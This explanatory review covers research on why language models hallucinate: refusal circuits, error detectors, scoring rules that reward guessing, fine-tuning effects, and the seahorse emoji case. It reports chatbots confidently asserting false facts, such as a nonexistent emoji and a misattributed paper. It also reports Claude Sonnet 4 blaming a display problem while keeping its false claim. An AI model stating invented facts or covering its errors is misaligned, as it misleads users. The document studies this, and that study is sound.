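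Without the chat format, Claude continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but a sport nearly always follows those words. When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the chat version, features related to sport still push towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes harder towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any user message activate this group, so refusal appears to be the default. Another group, which responds to unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" features.

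Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activates features specific to him, which in turn activate more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, so nothing opposes the push towards "Basketball". On this account, an unfamiliar name leads to a refusal mainly because it doesn't activate the features that would suppress the refusal.

The interventions mostly supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned them down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and most changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of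 the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

The same mechanism can explain some made-up answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned down those known-entity and known-answer features far enough, Claude refused to answer. The features had responded to Karpathy's name even though Claude apparently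 couldn't recall a paper he wrote.

### An invented book by a famous author

Suppose a user asks a model when Agatha Christie published *Murder at Pellow Quay*, a title invented for this example. The author's name is familiar to the model, but the title is not. Words such as "when" and "published" make the model more likely to answer with a year, and what it has learned about Christie makes some years more likely than others. If it gives a date, it will probably choose one from her career, which makes the error harder to notice.

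But the chat format also switches on the "can't answer" features. The title should strengthen them, since no training text linked those words to a novel by Christie. The model may still detect that the title is unfamiliar despite her fame. In Gemma, the unknown-name feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine" even though the sentence called it a Beatles song.

But Christie's name also activates the known-entity features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The first token of the reply depends on which influence is stronger. If the suppression is stronger, the reply will probably give a year. If the user had credited the book to an unknown writer, there would be less suppression and a refusal would be more likely.

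This prediction is based on the Karpathy case, but the question about Karpathy contained no unfamiliar name. Here, the unfamiliar title gives the model an extra warning sign. Researchers could test the explanation by turning down the features that Christie's name activates and checking whether the model's answer then expresses doubt about the book.

### Errors that look like recall

If a familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model hasn't learned the fact, internal signs of familiarity can't guarantee that the answer is right. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, and reveal much less about whether the answer is true.

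They divide wrong answers into two kinds. In an unassociated hallucination, the model makes little use of the name. For example, it might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because Portland is a plausible city. In an associated hallucination, it uses a strong link to the subject that happens to be the wrong one, as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. (The paper's example of a correct answer from the same link is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the mistake is evidently an easy one to make.)

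The researchers gave 12,293 incomplete factual statements to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error "associated". Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 "unassociated" ones.

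The associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Disrupting the same parts of the model had similar effects on both, and their vectors at the end of the prompt overlapped. Unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, probably because the model had added little information about the subject beyond what the statement's wording supplied.

This resemblance is partly a result of the labelling. The researchers selected associated errors because they depended on attention to the name, so strong attention to the name was expected. The researchers also altered the vectors for the name and for the end of the prompt. Those results are more independent evidence, because the researchers had not used these vectors for labelling.

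The distinction greatly affects attempts to detect errors from inside the model. The researchers tested five signals on Llama and scored each by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen error and a randomly chosen correct answer in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the name's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 |
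| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the vector at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A detector built this way would catch many made-up claims about obscure people but would often miss false claims about famous ones. For roughly the least popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors.

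In the most popular of the researchers' three groups, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. So even for well-known subjects, most errors were unassociated, the kind that is easier to detect, but nearly a third were associated.

Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues used examples of unassociated errors to train Llama to refuse, and it then refused 82% of new cases of that kind. It also refused 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals on familiar subjects did not separate wrong answers from right ones.

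An older study of Llama 2, *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty, 2024), may help explain why popular subjects attract such errors. On questions about popular subjects, the model's internal predictions settled on the answer in earlier layers, and the model attended less to the words that identify the subject and the requested fact. This may be compatible with the finding that Gemma attends more to known names, because that finding concerned particular attention components, while the Llama 2 figures average over all such components. The Llama 2 evidence is only correlational and comes from groups of 50 questions.

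Internal states do seem to contain some information about correctness. The best probe in the table scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is poor but better than guessing. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

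A probe can also score well by picking up clues in the question. If most of a model's errors concern recent events, for example, a probe that detects the year 2025 will appear to detect errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question's text and basic labels such as its subject area. On a set of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's internal state improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by no more than about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. On balanced samples from two other question sets, Llama 3.2 3B's internal state added 21 to 25 points.

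Much of Llama's advantage remained when a probe trained on one set was applied to another. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Whether that caused the difference is unknown. The study also didn't separate associated from unassociated errors, so even Llama's extra signal might mostly reflect whether the model could recall anything about the subject.

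### Recognising a name and acting on it

Recent work supports the idea that models represent familiarity, but shows that many don't use it when they write. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. Even in the smallest model, a probe could distinguish famous athletes from fabricated ones almost perfectly, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of the fabricated athletes.

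The study also gave the same prompts to Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model that does refuse. It refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. The signal seems to measure familiarity rather than existence, since Gemma was at least as likely to refuse a question about an obscure real athlete as one about an invented athlete. This fits PhantomBench's finding that models' abstention rates on invented names tend to rise and fall with those on rare ones. Inside the Polish models, however, the familiarity signal did separate obscure athletes and other little-known entities from fabricated ones, with scores of 0.65 to 0.82 depending on the type of entity.

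A follow-up study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covered 1,200 real Polish people and cities of varying popularity and 240 fabricated ones. Probes could separate the real names from the fabricated ones in all four model families. In models trained heavily on Polish text, the signal also rose with a name's popularity, but in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 it hardly did. Two of the Polish models were general-purpose models with further pretraining on Polish text, and both showed a clearer link with popularity than the originals. This supports the explanation that familiarity depends on how often a name appeared in a model's training data.

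The follow-up also tested causation in Gemma-4-12B by steering it along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering one way raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering the opposite way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. This drop is much larger than the slight reduction in Gemma 2, and shows that the signal can control refusals in both directions in a more recent model. But Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the twelve models that refused without steering, so the causal evidence comes from one model. The largest Qwen model in the study, with 14 billion weights, had a similar internal signal but still answered confidently, and was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of names.

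The difference also appears in models' behaviour. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that one group of models often refused when asked about little-known names, while another always produced a confident-looking biography.

In other models, refusal may not be the default at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before each response, they compared the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

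margin = (best answering score) − (best abstaining score)

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched the models' behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The researchers then learned an adjustable setting for every model component and kept the components whose settings affected the margin, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

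This looks like the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is on by default and recognising a name turns it off. Both accounts may be accurate for the models they describe, since developers post-train their models differently. They also cover different problems. Nguyen and colleagues tested questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the information needed, but not unfamiliar names. They extended a method for improving abstention to models with 27 to 35 billion weights. The steering experiments on names used models with at most 12 billion, except for those on Claude, whose size Anthropic doesn't publish.

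Refusals can also depend on something other than familiarity. Qwen3-1.7B answered about two-thirds of Kazei's obscure questions wrongly and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. But the year doesn't fully explain the refusals, because the model's internal state predicted whether it would refuse or answer wrongly 7.4 percentage points better than the question's text did.

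Steering Qwen made every response begin like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing Qwen to start with the same words, without changing its internal state, produced the same proportion of refusals. Counting refusals by their opening words can therefore overstate the effect of steering. When Kazei steered in the opposite direction, most refusals became wrong answers, while correct answers stayed correct. The direction seems to affect whether Qwen starts to refuse, but not which facts it can recall. Kazei also looked for a distinct feature behind the invented answers and found none, which suggests that Qwen invents an answer by the process it normally uses to answer, but without the fact.

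## Why training rewards an answer over "I don't know"

Most users would rather read "I don't know" than an invented date, but training often produces models that invent one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces a model that guesses when it lacks a fact, even if everything in its training text is true. Post-training could correct this, but developers compare models on tests that give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Nature published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

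"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From judging statements to producing them

The pretraining argument compares producing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can judge statements without extra training because it already assigns a probability to each one. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as an error otherwise.

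With V as the set of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when producing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements it rates above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and, for now, that the model always answers with a date. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information about which is right, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right one. The rule is therefore correct on the false half of the statements and wrong on the true half, an error rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum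 error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error. It avoids the bound because it puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, which makes δ large. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and training favours such improvements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for a model that keeps matching its training text in this way. Post-training can and should break this match.

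### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the authors estimate the minimum error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once:

singleton rate = (number of questions answered exactly once) / N

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

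The singleton rate matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the training examples concern someone who appears only once, then roughly a fifth of future questions will concern people who don't appear at all, and the model has to guess their birthdays. It won't necessarily get the birthdays that appear once wrong, since it might memorise them.

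The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is calibrated (δ is zero), the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. The simple version of the claim therefore holds only with a lot of training data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be much higher than that rate.

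The proof assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, with one right answer and one way of writing it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Real conditions are messier, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates.

The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and papers also tend to appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

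The bound also doesn't set a minimum error rate for questions about invented things, because it assumes that test questions follow the training distribution, which would hardly ever include a question about the Dock Hill miners' strike. It is still loosely relevant, because a model with no training examples of a name is in the same position as one that has never seen a person's birthday. It has many possible dates and little reason to prefer one.

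### What a guess is worth on a test

Developers could use post-training to teach the model to admit when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

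The authors propose subtracting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. If p is the chance of being right, an answer is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 10% guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2 in one place, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

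| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of a 10% guess | Value of "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including ones for science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests out of 10. Going by its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

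They also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response, first with the plain question and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
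| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With the plain question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, and the share it answered correctly rose by about 6 points, so roughly one in ten of its extra answers was right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, as in the example above, is therefore quite realistic.

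This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they caused any particular model to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The scores affect models indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and versions of a model partly by them. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strongly this affects the finished models.

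Developers can clearly resist the pressure to reward an answer over "I don't know". GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the SimpleQA questions, and Llama 3.1 8B refused most of the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens. Their developers released them even though declining to answer lowered their accuracy scores.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have long penalised wrong answers, and some American and Indian examinations have done so too. The paper's main addition is to state the penalty in the prompt, which it calls an open rubric. It also recommends that developers of established tests adopt this approach, because separate hallucination tests get little attention.

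One experiment tested how scoring affects the choice between two systems by applying a simple check to four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know". The table gives average scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated: without → with the check | Penalty of 1 stated: without → with the check |
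| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 17 |

The check reduced errors, but a developer judging by accuracy would reject it for all four models. Most of the reversal comes from applying the penalty rather than from telling the models about it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it, the check still improved every score, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 28. Stating the penalty helped separately by making the models more cautious. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22.

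The researchers also report that the check improves accuracy when the prompt states that there is no penalty. But in that condition they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the gain isn't evidence about abstention. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher.

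Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, a model could learn to follow the stated penalties on tests and still guess in ordinary use, where people rarely state a confidence threshold. Tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but someone has to decide how harmful each error is. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the preprint, points out that the idea that training rewards guessing isn't new.

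Some developers already report scores that penalise errors. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. By that measure, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 on the plain SimpleQA questions and o4-mini about −56.

### A guess that can never be right

The incentive argument doesn't directly explain why models answer questions about things that don't exist. Guessing an obscure birthday occasionally earns a point, but no date for the invented Dock Hill miners' strike can be right. A guess about the strike earns no more than "I don't know", and it earns less than pointing out that there was no strike if the test gives credit for that. Since questions about invented things don't reward guessing, the habit must carry over from questions that do have answers.

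It could carry over because a model often can't tell an invented name from an obscure real one. Let e be the chance that a thing with an unfamiliar name exists, and c the chance that the model would guess correctly if it did. Suppose the test gives one point for a correct answer and one for correctly rejecting an invented thing. On average, guessing scores e × c and rejecting the question scores 1 − e. If c is 0.1, rejecting scores higher only when e is below about 0.91, which means that more than about 9% of the questions with unfamiliar names must be about invented things. An ordinary test of factual knowledge includes almost none, so a model does best on it by assuming that everything exists.

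This account describes only what the scoring favours. To show that training works this way, researchers have to change the rewards or examples for one group of questions and see how the model responds to other questions.

### How rewards change the default answer

The closest thing to a controlled test of the incentive argument predates the argument itself. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a fine-tuned model has a default response to unfamiliar questions. During fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples), the model can't easily learn the correct answer to each unfamiliar question. It can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get and making the same blind guess for all of them.

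In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the unfamiliar questions so that half the correct answers were B and half were C. Among the familiar questions, all four letters were equally common as correct answers. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

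In another experiment, the researchers used trivia questions and labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity. The choice of which questions to label evidently matters, not just the number of labels.

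Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn higher rewards more likely. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3. In one version abstaining also earned −3, and in the other it earned 0. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models that earned −3 for abstaining guessed more, and those that earned 0 for it abstained more.

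These rewards are versions of the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues discuss. Adding 3 to every reward and dividing the result by 5 doesn't change which response is best, but it turns the version that punishes abstention into ordinary accuracy scoring, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the other version, abstaining is then worth 0.6, so a model should answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right.

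The experiment supports the claim that rewarding guesses makes models guess, at least when developers apply the rewards directly in training. But the training and test questions came from the same sets, and all of them had answers. If a model treats an invented name like any other unfamiliar name, the default it learned in training should apply there too. In PhantomBench, abstention on invented names correlated with abstention on rare ones, which makes this plausible. A direct test would be to train models under each reward scheme, using only questions with answers, and then ask them about invented names.

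### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

The example answers used in post-training can also encourage guessing. When a person writes an answer that the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model practises stating something it has no basis for. Researchers had suspected for years that this teaches it to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. They used questions from Wikidata about facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. They ran the model 170 times on each question, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classified the 36% of facts it never got right as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested each copy on other questions.

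The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had hardly learned them. If they continued for 50 passes through the data, until the model had learned everything, the harm was large. For a copy trained only on unknown facts, continuing lowered the overall score from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably got right from 95.6% to 55.8%.

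A simple equation describes the pattern across all the mixtures:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. Learning unknown facts thus did about as much harm as learning known ones did good.

Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that the researchers had kept out of training, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). Training a model on where unfamiliar places are can therefore make it worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers without a basis. The result is good evidence that a habit can spread between subjects, but the test included no questions about invented things.

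They then took a training set of half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. As a share of all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. The relabelled model looks worse on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, it would score about +14 per 100 questions and the other model −14. Changing the training labels produced the conflict between accuracy and abstention that Kalai and colleagues describe.

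The main limitation is that Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, which is now several generations old. They report that Meta applied similar insights when training Llama 3, by keeping example answers in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. A follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), tries to separate the effects of different kinds of new knowledge and different tasks. It also cites evidence that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer in unrelated contexts. This side effect would be more specific than a general habit of guessing, and both could contribute to hallucinations.

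### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

More recent post-training often rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. These problems nearly always have answers, so the training gives a model little reason to say that a question has no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models abstain on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises, and others lacked necessary information or had no known answer. One gave a drug's dose per kilogram and asked how much to give a dog, but left out the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Expressing doubt or warning about the question counted as abstaining. Another model judged the responses and agreed with people on 88% of those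 they had also labelled.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, the subject that reasoning training had improved most. When the researchers removed a mathematical problem's background and left only the final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing details and answered anyway. Models make a similar mistake when they assume that a named thing exists.

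Giving the models more room to reason generally raised their accuracy on answerable questions, while abstention stayed flat or fell. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't tell the user.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, though. Both reasoning models learned mainly from worked solutions written by a larger model, and may have copied its tendency to always reach an answer. Tülu 3, an open family of models, gives better evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention in most categories. The last stage, which rewarded checkable answers in mathematics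 and instruction-following, reduced it.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) also found that reinforcement training made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. The paper attributes this to rewards that fail to discourage overconfident answers. Adding artificial unanswerable mathematics problems to the training reduced the effect. Together with the Tülu result, this is the most direct evidence that habits learned on answerable questions carry over to unanswerable ones. Neither study examines invented names separately, and a problem with missing numbers may be easier to recognise as unanswerable than a question about a festival with a plausible invented name.

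The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Some newer models did better with more reasoning in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues and, less clearly, in PhantomBench. Those studies varied whether or how much a model reasoned, whereas AbstentionBench and the Tülu comparison also examined what training had changed. Training could make a model too ready to answer, and extra reasoning could still help it notice a false premise.

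## When texts suggest that a nonexistent thing is real: the seahorse emoji and an invented disease

Nobody had written about the Dock Hill miners' strike before Jung and Gonen invented it, so a model that gives its date did not learn that date from a text about the strike. Texts that treat other nonexistent things as real are easy to find. Many people have written that they remember a seahorse emoji, although Unicode, the standard that gives each character and emoji a number that phones and computers recognise, has never included one. In 2024, a Swedish researcher published fake papers about an invented eye disease to see whether chatbots would repeat their claims.

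### What chatbots said about the seahorse emoji

On 6 September 2025, an X user posted a screenshot of ChatGPT struggling with the seahorse emoji, according to the website *Seahorse Benchmark*, and other people began asking their own chatbots about it. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collected some of the answers. Asked whether there was a seahorse emoji, ChatGPT said yes and produced a row of fish and other sea animals. It then presented a unicorn as the official emoji, withdrew that answer and offered a dragon. In another user's chat, it went through dozens of emojis and wrote "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER" before offering the unicorn again.

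Claude Sonnet 4 also answered that the seahorse emoji exists, then produced a unicorn and a wave. It apologised for not displaying emojis reliably, but repeated that the seahorse was definitely in the standard set. Google's AI Mode correctly answered that there was no such emoji and that many people falsely remember one. *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, an article from the German technology site heise, reports that Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly in the site's test, and that both mentioned a blog post about the phenomenon. In the same test, ChatGPT eventually reached the right answer and suggested combining two existing emojis.

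These are single conversations, so they don't show how often each chatbot failed. Tangermann blames ChatGPT's eagerness to please the user. That may have played a part, but a user who asks "Is there a seahorse emoji?" hasn't said which answer would please them.

### Reading a model's answer before it is finished

The blog post that Gemini and Meta AI had information about was *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) by Theia Vogel, an independent researcher. She used the logit lens, a technique from *interpreting GPT*, a post about the inner workings of GPT-2.

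A model turns its last internal vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It has a stored vector u for each token, and the score measures how well the two match:

score of token t = uₜ · norm(x_L)

Here x_L is the vector after the last layer, norm rescales it, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. These scores are the logits, which the model converts into probabilities. The lens applies the same formula to the vector from an earlier layer, x_ℓ:

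score at layer ℓ = uₜ · norm(x_ℓ)

According to Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, the result shows which tokens the model would favour if it had to output one at that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly how the answer formed.

According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), Vogel found a state in the late layers that worked like "seahorse + emoji". Models normally prepare an emoji this way. To write a fish emoji, a model builds a vector that combines "fish" and "emoji", and the final step finds a good match. In a short explanation included in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, Brian Huang compares this to how a model writes "hello", by building a vector close to the one stored for that word.

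There is no seahorse emoji, so no token matches the model's vector for it. The final step still compares that vector with every token, and the software picks one of those with the highest scores. An invented example shows which tokens tend to score highest. Suppose vectors have only three numbers, standing for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji", and the model has built (1, 1, 2).

| Candidate | Stored vector | Score |
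| --- | --- | --- |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 2) | 5 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| A seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 2) | 6 |

The fish and the horse tie for first place among the tokens that exist, because each matches the "emoji" part of the vector and one of the two animal parts. In a real model, small differences would break the tie, which fits the mix of fish, horses and unicorns in people's screenshots.

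Models can't write a seahorse emoji because Unicode has never given it a number, so no sequence of tokens spells it. A model that starts writing an emoji has to finish with a different one. Spicker attributes the failure to a fixed vocabulary that has no seahorse token, which is slightly too simple. Many models can spell out any Unicode character from smaller pieces, and they write some emojis as two or more tokens, so they can write an emoji that has no token of its own.

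### Why the model keeps trying

Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model processes it like any other token. It can easily recognise a unicorn, for example, so a correction becomes a likely continuation. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a user named van der Meulen, whose theory adds that statements followed by corrections are very common in training text. The model then tries again, builds much the same vector as before, and produces another similar but wrong emoji.

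The model could stop by concluding that there is no seahorse emoji. But if it has already written "Yes, there is", the earlier text supports the idea that the emoji exists and the last attempt was a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4's apology fits this pattern. It attributed the error to the way it displayed emojis and kept the false claim that the emoji exists.

The lens is limited evidence for this account. It relies on middle layers representing tokens the same way as the last layer, which they often do only roughly. A later version, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer and predicts the model's final output better. But both lenses show only what a vector resembles. A steering experiment could test whether the "seahorse + emoji" state causes the wrong emoji.

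The lens also requires access to the model's internal vectors. Spicker says Vogel's analysis covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, but an outside researcher could have applied the lens only to Llama 3, the only one of the four with published weights. The explanation probably also applies to ChatGPT and Claude, since they produce tokens in the same general way and made similar mistakes, but that is an inference from their behaviour.

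### Why it said yes in the first place

Vogel's account of the output explains why the model produces a fish, but not why it tried to write a seahorse. Spicker treats these as one problem. He argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails, so better factual training wouldn't help. But whether the emoji exists is a fact about the world, and the models had it wrong. A model that knew there was no seahorse emoji would have no reason to start writing one.

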